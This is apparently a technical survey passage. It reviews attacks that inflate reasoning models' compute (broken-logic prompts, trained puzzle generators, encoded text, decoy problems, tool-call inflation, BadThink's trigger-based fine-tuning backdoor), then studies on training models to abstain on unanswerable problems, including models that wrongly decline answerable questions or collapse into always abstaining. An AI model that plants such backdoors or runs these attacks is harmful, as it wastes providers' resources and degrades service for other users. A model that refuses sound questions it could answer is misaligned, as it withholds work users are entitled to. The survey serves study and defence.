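Decoy problems belong to an older family of attacks that make a computer do needless work. Many programs are fast on typical data but very slow on a few unusual inputs, which an attacker can send deliberately. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) did this to hash tables, a common way to store data for quick lookup. Carefully chosen entries turn a hash table into a long list that the program has to search item by item. Using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem, they overloaded a server running Bro, a program that monitors networks for intruders. After six minutes, the server was dropping up to 71% of its traffic.

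Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to neural networks in *Sponge Examples*. A sponge example is an input designed to make a network use as much energy and time as possible. Language models were especially vulnerable, with energy use and delay often rising about 30-fold. One reason is that a misspelled or unfamiliar word splits into more tokens than a common word of the same length, so the model has more to process. On Microsoft Azure's live translation service, a 50-character input raised the response time from one millisecond to six seconds.

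Attackers can increase the computation a model does more easily when it is a reasoning model. The length of a reasoning trace depends on how hard the input seems to the model, so a short problem in plain English can produce many thousands of tokens. The newer attacks differ mainly in what the attacker controls, which may be the question, a document, the training data or an agent's tools.

### Problems with broken logic

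In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) developed an attack that exploits the missing-premise failure. They used a search program to mix facts and questions from different mathematics problems and keep the versions that produced the longest responses. The resulting problems may lack necessary facts, include irrelevant ones or ask about something the text never mentions. The attacker only needs to send text to the model and read its responses. The search took about 60 queries per model.

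The researchers tested four models on the broken problems, intact ones, and Fan and colleagues' missing-premise questions. The table shows average tokens per response.

| Model | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, premise removed | GSM8K, broken logic | MATH, intact | MATH, premise removed | MATH, broken logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 343 | 3,093 | 4,121 | 355 | 4,323 | 8,817 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 765 | 1,521 | 4,082 | 3,618 | 7,184 | 13,007 |
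| o3 | 367 | 1,038 | 1,405 | 416 | 1,177 | 1,618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 530 | 409 | 987 | 2,889 | 8,043 | 12,147 |

Responses to problems whose logic the search had broken were 1.3 to 2.7 times as long as responses to missing-premise questions. On GSM8K problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses were shorter than normal when a premise was missing, but nearly twice as long as normal when the logic was broken.

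The abstract of *Inducing Overthink* reports an increase in response length of up to 26.1 times. This figure matches R1's longest response to a broken MATH problem (12,206 tokens) divided by its longest response to an intact one (467 tokens), both from a single run that started with ten problems. The 467 is suspiciously small, because R1's average on intact MATH problems was 3,200 tokens in Fan and colleagues' measurements and 1,259 in another of Wang and colleagues' own experiments.

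Averages over ten runs are a better guide, though the model isn't named in the results. Broken logic multiplied the average response length by about 8 on MATH and 11 on GSM8K and SVAMP. Responses to broken logic were on average 2.3 times as long as responses to a missing premise on MATH, 3.0 times on GSM8K and 1.9 times on SVAMP. The factor of 2.3 is doubtful, because the missing-premise average for MATH (8,718 tokens) nearly equals the average for the longest response in each run (8,819).

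The search may also inflate the results. Response length varies by chance, so a search that keeps the inputs with the longest responses will keep some whose responses were long only by chance. Testing the inputs on a different model removes much of this bias. When Wang and colleagues developed broken problems on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and gave them to the four larger models, average response length rose by a factor of 1.7 to about 9. The largest increase was for R1 on MATH, where the published factor is 7.1 but the averages beside it (1,259 and 11,697 tokens) give 9.3.

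The attack also worked outside mathematics. Average length rose from 1,390 to 8,138 tokens on programming tasks, from 530 to 2,081 on scientific reasoning, and from 1,944 to 6,141 on open-ended conversation.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to follow the link between a problem's facts and its question, and keep re-evaluating when they can't find one. This is close to the hypothesis that a model keeps reasoning until an answer passes a check. But the experiment does not separate the effect of a missing fact from that of an irrelevant one. It also measured only length, so it does not show how often the models recognised that a problem was broken.

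Since a broken problem has no correct answer, this attack suits someone who sends the problem themselves and doesn't pay by the token, such as a user with a free account or a flat subscription. Kumar and colleagues object that the inputs are visibly mangled and a consistency check would easily catch them. People would notice a question unrelated to the story before it. A provider would still have to apply such a check carefully, because honest users also send incomplete questions and should be asked for the missing fact rather than rejected.

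### Puzzles written by another model

An attacker can also use puzzles that look like ordinary requests. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible. The attacker needs an open model and the hardware to train it, but only ordinary user access to the target. They tested the puzzles on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Eight were reasoning models.

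The best version produced an average of 18,759 tokens per response. How large an increase this is depends on the comparison.

| Input | Average tokens | ReasoningBomb's average as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1,158 | 16.2 |
| Common-sense questions (SimpleBench) | 4,267 | 4.4 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11,926 | 1.6 |
| Puzzles from the same attacker model before training | 12,201 | 1.5 |

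Liu, Wang and colleagues report an increase of six to seven times over ordinary queries, which is the average of the first two rows. Most of the effect doesn't depend on the special training, since the untrained model's puzzles already produced about two-thirds as many tokens as the trained model's. Some of the puzzles may be ill-posed, because the examples used to start the training included contradictory constraints.

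They also report an "amplification ratio" of 287. This is the length of the output divided by the length of the input, so it is not comparable with the amplification factor. Any short, hard question gets a high ratio, and the competition problems scored 97.

To estimate the harm to other users, Liu, Wang and colleagues simulated a server with eight graphics processors that handled one request at a time. When 10% of requests were malicious and responses were limited to about 32,000 tokens, the malicious requests took up 64.3% of the computing time. The number of ordinary requests served fell from 8.5 to 4.3 per minute. Lowering the limit to about 4,000 tokens reduced the malicious requests' share of computing time to 27.4%.

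The ordinary requests in this simulation were SimpleQA questions, which need little reasoning. The malicious requests' 64.3% share means that each took about 16 times as long as an ordinary one. If responses to ordinary requests were as long as those to SimpleBench questions, the ratio would be about 4.4 and the malicious share would fall to roughly a third. Commercial servers also usually process many requests at once, so the simulation is only a rough guide to the damage an attack would do to them.

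### Encoded text and irrelevant sentences

*ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces some of the characters in a request with a numerical code. The model has to decode these characters before it can be sure what the task is, whereas it can ignore a decoy problem and still answer the user. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals and can encode either their own prompt or part of a document that an application will retrieve.

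On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the attack increased o3's average response from 769 to 2,153 tokens, a factor of 2.8, and o3 still solved 97.6% of the tasks. On competition mathematics, the attack added more tokens (3,200 to 3,600, compared with about 1,400 on HumanEval), but the factor was only about 1.4 because o3 already used 8,600 to 10,000 tokens without the attack. The other models tested were o3-mini, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. The highest factor was 3.6, for o3-mini on HumanEval, and accuracy changed by less than six percentage points in every test.

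These increases are modest, and anyone who reads the input will see the code. But they show that a model can waste tokens on work the request requires, as well as on irrelevant problems it wrongly treats as part of its task.

CatAttack, which Rajeev and colleagues published in 2025, is a simpler attack that adds an irrelevant sentence to a question. The attacker finds suitable sentences with a cheaper model and reuses them on the target. Kumar and colleagues report that this more than triples the odds of a wrong answer, and Zhu and colleagues describe longer responses as a side effect. When Liu, Wang and colleagues ran CatAttack on their ten models, responses averaged 4,628 tokens, far below the 11,926 for unaltered competition problems. It therefore looks weak as a slowdown attack, and the wrong answers make it easier for users to notice that something is wrong.

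### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can influence a model's training can slow it down without searching for difficult inputs. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who controls a few of a model's training updates can make it use more energy and time on every input.

*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) applies a more selective version to reasoning. The attacker alters part of a developer's fine-tuning data so that the model writes a very long trace whenever a particular phrase, called a trigger, appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, the model should behave normally. The researchers tested several open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including models distilled from R1, and report that traces on MATH-500 became more than 17 times as long while the final answers stayed consistent.

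BadThink's poisoned examples put a long passage of natural-sounding filler before the normal reasoning, and the model learns to reproduce this pattern. The added text has little to do with the problem's difficulty. Fan and colleagues had already shown that 50 of R1's responses were enough to teach an ordinary model to write long traces. BadThink makes this behavior conditional on a phrase that the attacker chooses.

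This attack requires more influence than the others. Liu, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% to 40% of the fine-tuning data, which would be a lot to slip into a large public collection. A company that fine-tunes a model for someone else could do it more easily. The attacker must also get the trigger to the model, either in their own requests or in other people's.

### Tool use in agents

An agent can also waste resources by calling tools too often, such as when it keeps searching the web or rereading files. OTora, an attack by Li and colleagues, first provokes excessive tool calls and then adds material that lengthens the reasoning between them. According to Kumar and colleagues, the attack keeps the agent's answers accurate, but the attacker has to refine the input repeatedly against the running agent.

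Additional tool calls can raise costs more than proportionally, because the model usually rereads the earlier conversation at each step. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of input and every call adds 1,000. The model reads 290,000 input tokens over 20 calls and 980,000 over 40, so doubling the calls more than triples the input. Many providers charge less for input they have recently processed, which reduces the difference in cost. Counting only reasoning tokens would miss this extra input.

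### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table lists the main figure for each attack with a usable measurement, including the decoy attack.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Reported increase | Compared with | Answer should stay correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken logic | The question | 8 to 11× (average of ten runs) | Intact problems | No correct answer exists |
| ReasoningBomb | The question | 6 to 7× | Two sets of ordinary questions | Not required |
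| ExtendAttack | The wording of a question or document | 2.8× (o3, HumanEval) | The same tasks without the code | Yes |
| Decoy problems | A document | 46× (o1, SQuAD) | The same questions with a clean document | Yes |
| BadThink | Training data and a trigger | Over 17× (MATH-500) | Normal traces | Yes |

This table doesn't show that decoy problems are the strongest attack or that encoded text is the weakest. The figure for decoys is the highest of many and is measured against a baseline of only 160 tokens. ReasoningBomb's puzzles produced over 18,000 tokens, which would be a factor of more than 100 against a baseline that low. Attackers who only want to use up computing time can choose any puzzle, whereas someone who plants a decoy has to work with whatever the user asks and avoid spoiling the answer.

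Even the same kind of attack gives very different results in different studies. When Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the decoy attack, GPT-5 averaged 11,301 tokens, three to four times as many as in Kumar and colleagues' main tests on factual questions. R1 averaged 1,067, a third or less of its earlier figures. Across the ten models they tested, the averages ranged from 58 to 31,498 tokens.

Zhu and colleagues also tried decoys on programming tasks. On HumanEval, decoys made o3-mini's responses 11 times as long, but o3's only 1.2 times as long. They report that o3 can identify a decoy as irrelevant and ignore it. Decoys also reduced accuracy much more than in Kumar and colleagues' tests on factual questions. On a harder set of programming tasks, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 15.3%.

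Both teams were comparing decoys with an attack of their own, and they may have put less work into tuning the decoys. For example, Zhu and colleagues used one fixed decoy template for all tasks, although decoys fitted to the document had much larger effects on R1 and GPT-5 in the original research. The two teams' tests still show that the published factors do not carry over to other tasks and models.

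Output limits also distort the comparison. In the ReasoningBomb experiments, the model Nemotron 3 averaged 32,530 tokens, close to its output limit, so a stronger attack could hardly have scored higher. A fair comparison would use the same models, user requests and output limits for every attack, and report both the added tokens and the change in accuracy.

### Evidence of real-world use

The measurements above come from researchers who attacked models to study the problem. Shumailov and colleagues slowed down a live commercial service, but only as a demonstration, and the service was a translator rather than a reasoning model. The estimate of ReasoningBomb's effect on other users comes from a simulation. These results show that slowdown attacks are possible, but give little evidence of how often anyone uses them.

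Liu, Wang and colleagues note that OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list of leading risks. The term covers excessive use of a model that leads to poor service or financial loss.

An attack may be hard to recognise in practice, because a long trace looks much like the trace for a difficult but legitimate question.

An attacker with a single account can do only limited financial damage. In the ReasoningBomb experiments, GPT-5 averaged at most 9,746 tokens per puzzle, which would cost about 10 cents at its list price. Someone with a $20 subscription would have to send just over 200 such puzzles to use more than $20 worth of tokens at that price, and the provider's own costs are probably lower. Serious damage would therefore take many accounts, or planted text that many other people's requests bring into the model's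 input.

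## Does training on unanswerable problems teach models to abstain?

If ordinary reinforcement learning encourages models to guess, an obvious remedy is to add training questions on which only abstaining earns a reward. This has raised abstention in every model described below, often when such questions made up only a small share of the training set. But the trained models sometimes decline questions they could have answered, and it is hard to tell whether they have learned to check a question's premises or just to say "I don't know" more readily.

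### Five ways to break a competition problem

Shi and colleagues, who measured the fall in abstention after ordinary training, built the Synthetic Unanswerable Math set (SUM) to reverse it. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems, each in one of five ways.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Delete a key fact | Someone erases one number from a list of consecutive integers, but the problem no longer says where the list starts |
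| Make a key fact vague | "The set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" becomes a set of "some positive integers" |
| Add an impossible condition | A sequence that starts 1, 4 and rises in steps of 3 supposedly ends at 3n − 1, which those steps never reach |
| Ask about something absent | A problem about the hands of a clock at 2:15 asks for "the previous angle" |
| Delete the question | Five consecutive integers starting with a have average b |

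o3-mini chose a suitable method for each problem and could leave a problem alone. Two of the researchers checked a random sample and judged 86.9% of its rewrites correct, compared with 66.8% for GPT-4o. The two reviewers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests how hard it is to tell whether a competition problem still has an answer. If the sample is typical, about one in eight rewrites is faulty. Some of those may still be solvable, so training on them would reward a model for giving up on a sound question.

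In training, a model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares ordinary training with training in which SUM problems replaced 10% of the questions. The last column averages the published scores on five sets of answerable problems.

| Model | Abstention, word problems | Abstention, competition problems | Abstention, factual questions | Accuracy on sound problems |
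|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% to 81% | 1% to 73% | 1% to 94% | −2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% to 85% | 2% to 90% | 9% to 99% | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% to 4% | 0% to 1% | 16% to 35% | −2.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% to 79% | 0% to 75% | 1% to 70% | −2.0 points |

Shi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal. Accuracy fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons and rose in only one, so a small real loss is likely. The largest drops, of up to 10 points, were on a set of only 40 problems, so chance may explain much of them. Accuracy scores alone don't show whether the models declined to answer sound problems or got more of them wrong.

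The smallest model hardly learned to abstain when 10% of its training problems came from SUM, but its abstention rate reached about 90% when the share was 30%. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. If a model abstains once in 100 responses, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no abstention to reward.

### When a broken question looks like a hard one

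Accuracy on sound problems fell further when unanswerable problems made up a larger share of the training set. When SUM problems made up half of it, accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. These models also trained on half as many sound problems, which could explain part of the drop.

The reward itself could explain another part. Suppose a model thinks a question is broken with probability q, and would solve it with probability p if it is sound. Under the SUM reward, the expected rewards are

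abstain: q

answer: (1 − q) × p

If p is 0.5, abstaining is better once q exceeds one third, so the model should decline many questions that it thinks are probably sound. If half of all training questions are broken and the model cannot tell which, q is 0.5 and abstaining is better for any p below 1.

A penalty for abstaining on sound questions raises this threshold. With a penalty of 1, the expected reward for abstaining becomes q − (1 − q), and a model with p = 0.5 should abstain only if q is above 0.6.

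### Training with a penalty for needless abstention

Gu and colleagues used this penalty in "plain RL", a simple GRPO baseline for their method, Judge-Then-Solve. They took the training questions from Fan and colleagues' collection of missing-premise problems and their intact versions.

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Missing premise | – | 0 | 1 |

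When a group of responses to a missing-premise question contains both abstentions and invented answers, GRPO now reinforces the abstentions. If eight responses to a sound question include five correct answers, two wrong ones and one abstention, their advantages are about +0.71, −0.71 and −2.12 respectively, so the unnecessary abstention is penalised three times as heavily as each wrong answer.

The next table shows the results before and after this training.

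| | DeepSeek distillation, before | After | Qwen3, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the gap | 45.3% | 64.7% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| Abstained | 18.6% | 52.7% | 21.1% | 63.6% |
| Noticed it but answered | 26.7% | 12.0% | 31.8% | 5.8% |
| Tokens, incomplete questions | 2,606 | 1,765 | 2,839 | 1,200 |
| Answered sound questions | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Correct on sound questions | 91.8% | 90.3% | 97.5% | 96.1% |

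Both models abstained far more often, but did so in at most 1% of their responses to sound questions. On incomplete questions, the DeepSeek distillation's responses became 32% shorter and Qwen3's became 58% shorter. Rewarding abstention can shorten responses even without a reward for brevity, because a response that stops at the missing fact is usually shorter than one that goes on to invent it. The paper's appendix mentions a small length bonus in the plain reward, but the main text doesn't, and the tables list the version with a length bonus separately.

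The paper gives two detection rates for Qwen3 after training, 77.8% in the text and 69.4% in both tables, without explaining the difference. Dividing the 63.6% abstention rate by the detection rate gives about 92% with the lower figure and about 82% with the higher one. The paper reports that the model abstained in 91.7% of the cases it detected, so 77.8% is probably a mistake or a figure from another run.

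What errors remain depends on which rate is correct. If Qwen3 noticed the gap in 69.4% of cases, then it overlooked the gap in about 31%, and noticed it but answered anyway in about 6%. The DeepSeek distillation also overlooked the gap far more often than it noticed it and answered anyway. After plain training, the larger remaining problem is therefore that models miss the gap.

Training may not be necessary for gains of this size. When Gu and colleagues instead prompted the untrained models to check for missing information and answer briefly, abstention was 52.7% for the DeepSeek distillation and 65.8% for Qwen3. Accuracy on sound questions was 1 to 2 points lower than with training. The advantage of training is that users don't have to add the prompt.

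### A side effect on difficult mathematics

A model that learns to give up on unanswerable problems might also give up too early on hard but answerable ones. To check this, Gu and colleagues tested the models on 450 answerable problems from Omni-Math, 50 from each of nine difficulty levels. They measured pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight attempts is correct.

Qwen3's pass@8 rose from 86.4% to 86.9%, a difference of two problems, and the DeepSeek distillation's rose from 76.7% to 77.8%, a difference of five. These gains are too small to count as improvements, especially since the researchers trained each model only once. But they are good evidence against a large loss, at least when a model gets eight attempts.

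Qwen3's average response length fell from 44,000 to 34,800 tokens (21%), while the DeepSeek distillation's fell only from 25,300 to 24,400 (4%). These lengths are puzzling because the paper gives a limit of 16,384 tokens for the DeepSeek run and says that evaluation used the same settings. Either the Omni-Math test had a higher limit or the unit is wrong (44,000 characters would be very roughly 11,000 tokens). The percentage reductions would be about the same in either case.

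A language model also counted unproductive hesitation, such as returning to the same doubt without a new idea. Qwen3's responses contained 40% less of it, and the DeepSeek distillation's contained 28% less. Shorter responses have less room for hesitation, but the rate per token also fell by about a quarter in both models. Learning to abstain on incomplete questions may therefore reduce some of this hesitation on well-posed ones.

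### Rewarding the missing fact

"I don't know" is a poor reply when a user has left out a necessary fact, such as the discount on Kyle's book. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to abstain and say what is missing. On an unanswerable question, the model earned a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a second model judged that it had correctly identified why the question couldn't be answered. It lost 1 for abstaining on an answerable question. A separate reward for the correct format was the same for both kinds of question.

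This reward also discourages vague abstention. If the model would solve a sound version of the question half the time and can name the missing fact, it should abstain once it is 60% sure the question is broken, as under the previous scheme. If it cannot name the fact, it should abstain only when it is at least 83% sure.

The researchers first trained the model on 4,600 written examples, then used reinforcement learning on SUM problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. They tested it on about 2,900 questions from mathematics, medicine, general knowledge and other fields.

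| Version | Abstained, unanswerable | Also named the obstacle | Abstained, sound | Correct, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct) | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 63.9% | 50.4% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| Penalty of 1 (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| No unanswerable training questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

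The penalty works roughly as the arithmetic predicts. Without it, the model declined to answer more than a third of sound questions, and a penalty of 1 reduced this to about a fifth.

Liang and colleagues conclude that Abstain-R1 preserves performance on sound questions, because its accuracy is higher than the starting model's. The last row gives a stricter comparison, with a model trained without unanswerable questions. That model reached 67.5% accuracy, so learning to abstain reduced the improvement from training by about 10 points. Abstain-R1 also declined to answer 20 percentage points more of the sound questions. If the training otherwise had the same effect, it could have answered about half of these additional questions correctly.

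Most of the model's ability to name the obstacle came from the written examples. After reinforcement learning without them, the model abstained on 65.1% of unanswerable questions but named the obstacle on only 8.5%. Keeping the examples but removing the reward for naming the obstacle lowered the naming rate only from 55.1% to 50.2%.

The judge used in training rarely rewarded bad explanations, but it also rejected most good ones, which may have limited what models could learn from the reward. In a sample of 174 explanations for SUM problems, the stronger o4-mini accepted 153, and the training judge accepted only 59 of those 153.

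### Abstaining when the chance of success is low

The methods above label each training question as answerable or unanswerable. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary mathematics problems without such labels. A success is worth 1 and an error is worth 0. A safe fallback, which in mathematics is the reply "I don't know", is worth c, where c is between 0 and 1.

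If the model's chance of success is p, answering has an expected value of p. Abstaining is worth c, so it is better whenever p is below c. With c = 0.4, a model with a 30% chance of success should abstain, while one with a 50% chance should answer.

Training directly on these values can fail. When Arora and colleagues tried it with c = 0.4 and RLOO, a method that compares each response with the average of the others in its group, a small Qwen3 model learned to abstain on every training problem. Early in training, a weak model can easily raise its reward by always abstaining. If it solves 20% of problems, it earns an average of 0.2 per question by answering and 0.4 by abstaining. Once it abstains almost every time, all the responses in a group usually get the same reward, so the model gets almost no signal to start answering again.

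Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

for each problem. The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so even a few correct answers push strongly towards solving the problem. The proof that this signal persists applies to average updates, and a finite sample may contain no successes. In a maze task with c = 0.8, the model still collapsed into always choosing the fallback when it sampled 16 or 32 attempts per update, but not with 64.

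This objective has the same threshold but makes it less sharp. If a model attempts a problem a fraction a of the time, its probability of success is ap and its probability of error is a(1 − p). The objective is highest at

a = (1 − c) / (1 − p)

or at a = 1 if this exceeds 1. With c = 0.4, a model with a 20% chance should then attempt the problem 75% of the time, although the original values favour abstaining every time. In practice, training pushes harder towards abstention on very difficult problems, because a sample without any successes leaves only the term that penalises errors.

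Arora and colleagues trained one model at five values of c, each with its own instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". On AIME, a mathematics competition, their 4-billion-parameter model made errors on 79.1% of problems at c = 0 and 8.9% at c = 0.8, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If it almost never abstained at c = 0, it must have solved about 18% of the problems at c = 0.8 and abstained on about 73%. About two thirds of its answers would then have been correct, compared with about a fifth at c = 0.

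### "I cannot solve this" and "this has no answer"

GracefulRL teaches a model to judge its own chance of success rather than whether a question has an answer, but either judgment can lead the model to abstain. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their model abstains on problems beyond its ability as well as on unanswerable ones, and that AbstentionBench does not separate these cases.

The user needs to know whether a question is ill-posed or just too hard for the model. Someone who asks about Kyle's book should supply the discount, while someone with a sound but very hard problem should try a stronger model. "I don't know" doesn't tell them which to do. The chance of success can also be misleading on an ill-posed question, because the model may invent a premise that happens to give the answer in the key.

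The rewards for labelled questions have the opposite weakness. Gu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both deduct 1 when a model says it cannot solve a sound problem, but deduct nothing for a wrong answer. A model that cannot solve a sound problem therefore earns a higher reward by guessing than by abstaining. A combined scheme could give full credit for identifying a missing fact and partial credit for saying that a sound problem is too hard.

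### Transfer, and the look of a deleted premise

In SUM, o3-mini rewrote problems to make them unanswerable, while the answerable training problems kept their original wording. A model could therefore learn to recognise vague phrases, missing question marks or o3-mini's style instead of checking whether the facts determine an answer.

Shi and colleagues reject this explanation because abstention also rose on word problems that people had labelled and on factual questions unrelated to mathematics. The word problems are fairly good evidence that the models learned more than o3-mini's style, although deleted facts could leave similar traces in both sets. The factual questions, which come from SelfAware, are weaker evidence because the published result covers only the unanswerable ones and leaves out the dataset's 2,337 answerable questions. A model that answered "I don't know" to every factual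 question would have scored 100%, so the rise from 1% to 94% in Qwen2.5-7B could partly be indiscriminate abstention.

Liang and colleagues tested transfer on Abstain-QA, which the model had not seen in training. Abstention rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on unanswerable questions and from 15.3% to 16.8% on answerable ones, so the model became somewhat more selective. Among the unanswerable questions, abstention rose from 35.8% to 60.6% on those about facts of varying obscurity but stayed at about 15% on exam questions.

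Gu and colleagues also tested on history, science and medicine. Their published averages combine these subjects with problems like those in training, so they don't show how much of the improvement carried over to the new subjects.

The GracefulRL model cannot have learned to recognize deleted premises by their appearance, because its training problems had no premises deleted. On a sample of 8,220 AbstentionBench questions, its average F1 score rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, the more cautious setting. F1 combines the share of abstentions that are justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. An ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.590. However, 44.7% of the sample is unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would score about 0.62 on the pooled questions. This baseline is rough because the published score is an average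 over 20 datasets, but it suggests that the c = 0.8 model was only modestly better than one that never answers.

A more direct test for surface cues would have o3-mini reword answerable problems without removing any information. If a SUM-trained model abstained more often on the reworded versions than on the originals, it would be reacting to the rewording. Another test would move a necessary fact to an unusual place in the problem. A model that checks the premises should still find the fact and answer.

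## Can training make a model stop once it notices?

After plain training on missing-premise problems, the DeepSeek distillation still answered about one in five of the incomplete questions where it had noticed the gap, and its responses to incomplete questions averaged nearly 1,800 tokens. That training rewarded only the final response, so the model earned the same reward for abstaining no matter how long it reasoned first. Two methods from 2026 also base the reward on how the model reasons. Judge-Then-Solve makes the model write a verdict on the question before it starts solving, and SURE reduces the reward when the model keeps writing after it first mentions a gap.

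### A verdict before the solution

In Gu and colleagues' Judge-Then-Solve, the model starts its trace by listing what the question provides and what it asks for. It then checks whether anything necessary is missing and gives a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", the trace must stop there, and the model tells the user why it cannot answer. Otherwise, it solves the problem as usual.

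In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the question is how many slices are left. The model lists these facts, writes that relating the two slices to the fractions requires the total number of slices, and stops.

Models don't write such verdicts on their own, so the researchers first trained them on 1,091 example responses that GPT-5.2 wrote to complete and incomplete questions. Unlike the trained model, GPT-5.2 was told whether each question was answerable, so it only had to justify the verdict.

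The next stage uses GRPO with a reward that sums four terms. The format term is 1 if the verdict is in the right place and the trace stops or continues accordingly. The consistency term is 1 if the final response matches the verdict, which means an abstention after "unanswerable" or an answer, right or wrong, after "answerable". The task term is the reward from plain training, which ranges from −1 for a needless abstention to 1 for a success, but it counts only if the format and consistency terms are both 1. The totals in the table exclude the fourth term, which depends on length.

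| Question | Verdict | Final response | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Unanswerable | Abstains | 3 |
| Incomplete | Answerable | Invents an answer | 2 |
| Incomplete | Unanswerable | Invents an answer | 1 |
| Incomplete | Answerable | Abstains | 1 |
| Sound | Answerable | Correct answer | 3 |
| Sound | Answerable | Wrong answer | 2 |
| Sound | Unanswerable | Abstains | 1 |

When the model acts on its verdict, the reward for every outcome is 2 higher than in plain training, so the choice between abstaining and guessing stays the same. But a response that contradicts its own verdict now loses reward.

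The length term applies only to failures, so it does not push the model to shorten responses that are already correct. It raises or lowers the reward by at most 0.1. A shorter response gets a slightly higher reward when the model fails to abstain on an incomplete question, and a longer response does when the model fails to answer a sound question correctly.

This small term can still have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. Suppose all eight responses to an incomplete question give the verdict "answerable" and then invent an answer. Without the length term, they all earn 2 and the model learns nothing from them. With it, if their lengths are evenly spaced, the shortest response gets an advantage of about +1.5 and the longest about −1.5. The model then learns to guess in fewer words, but not to abstain. If one of the eight abstains, its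 much higher reward outweighs the length differences.

### How much the verdict helps

The table compares the finished method with the untrained models and two partial versions. The "No verdict" version uses supervised warm-up, reinforcement learning and the length term, but not the verdict format.

| Model and training | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Abstention given detection | Tokens, incomplete questions | Answered sound questions | Correct on sound questions |
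|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 2,606 | 100% | 91.8% |
| No verdict | 67.9% | 61.1% | 90.0% | 800 | 97.7% | 91.8% |
| No length term | 80.5% | 79.7% | 99.1% | 522 | 94.1% | 87.0% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 349 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3, untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 2,839 | 100% | 97.5% |
| No verdict | 78.0% | 69.2% | 88.7% | 437 | 98.4% | 95.0% |
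| No length term | 70.3% | 67.7% | 96.4% | 694 | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 343 | 94.7% | 93.4% |

Both models now abstain almost every time they notice a gap. This is partly because the format makes a model stop after writing "unanswerable" and attempt a solution after writing "answerable". The overall abstention rate is a better measure of success. The DeepSeek distillation abstained on 88.5% of incomplete questions, compared with 52.7% after plain training, and Qwen3 abstained on 72.4%, compared with 63.6%.

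Nearly all the remaining failures are gaps that the models did not mention. Qwen3 failed to mention 27.1% of the gaps, and it mentioned but ignored only 0.5%. The version of Qwen3 without a verdict mentioned more gaps (78.0%) but answered anyway in about 9% of cases, so the verdict raised abstention by only 3 points. One possible reason is that a model can avoid contradicting itself either by abstaining whenever it voices a doubt or by not voicing doubts about questions it intends to answer. The detection rate is based on the response text, so it cannot distinguish a gap the model missed from one it noticed but left out. In the DeepSeek distillation, the verdict format raised both detection and abstention by a lot, so hidden doubt is an unlikely explanation for that model's results.

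Before training, the DeepSeek distillation used about 1.5 times as many tokens on incomplete questions as on sound ones (2,606 versus 1,687). Afterwards, it used about 0.4 times as many (349 versus 845). Qwen3's ratio fell from about 1.1 to 0.4.

Adding the length term also shortened responses to sound questions, from an average of 1,573 tokens to 845 for the DeepSeek distillation and from 1,658 to 810 for Qwen3. This is surprising because the term favours longer responses when the model gets a sound question wrong. The pressure to be brief on incomplete questions probably carried over to sound ones.

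Gu and colleagues also measured the models' uncertainty about each next token on incomplete questions. It averaged 0.36 nats before Judge-Then-Solve training and 0.63 after. They interpret the increase as a sign that the trained model stays uncertain about the missing facts instead of confidently filling them in. But much of the increase could come from a difference in what the models write. The trained model mostly writes short prose about the question, while the untrained one writes long calculations, in which the next token is usually easier to predict.

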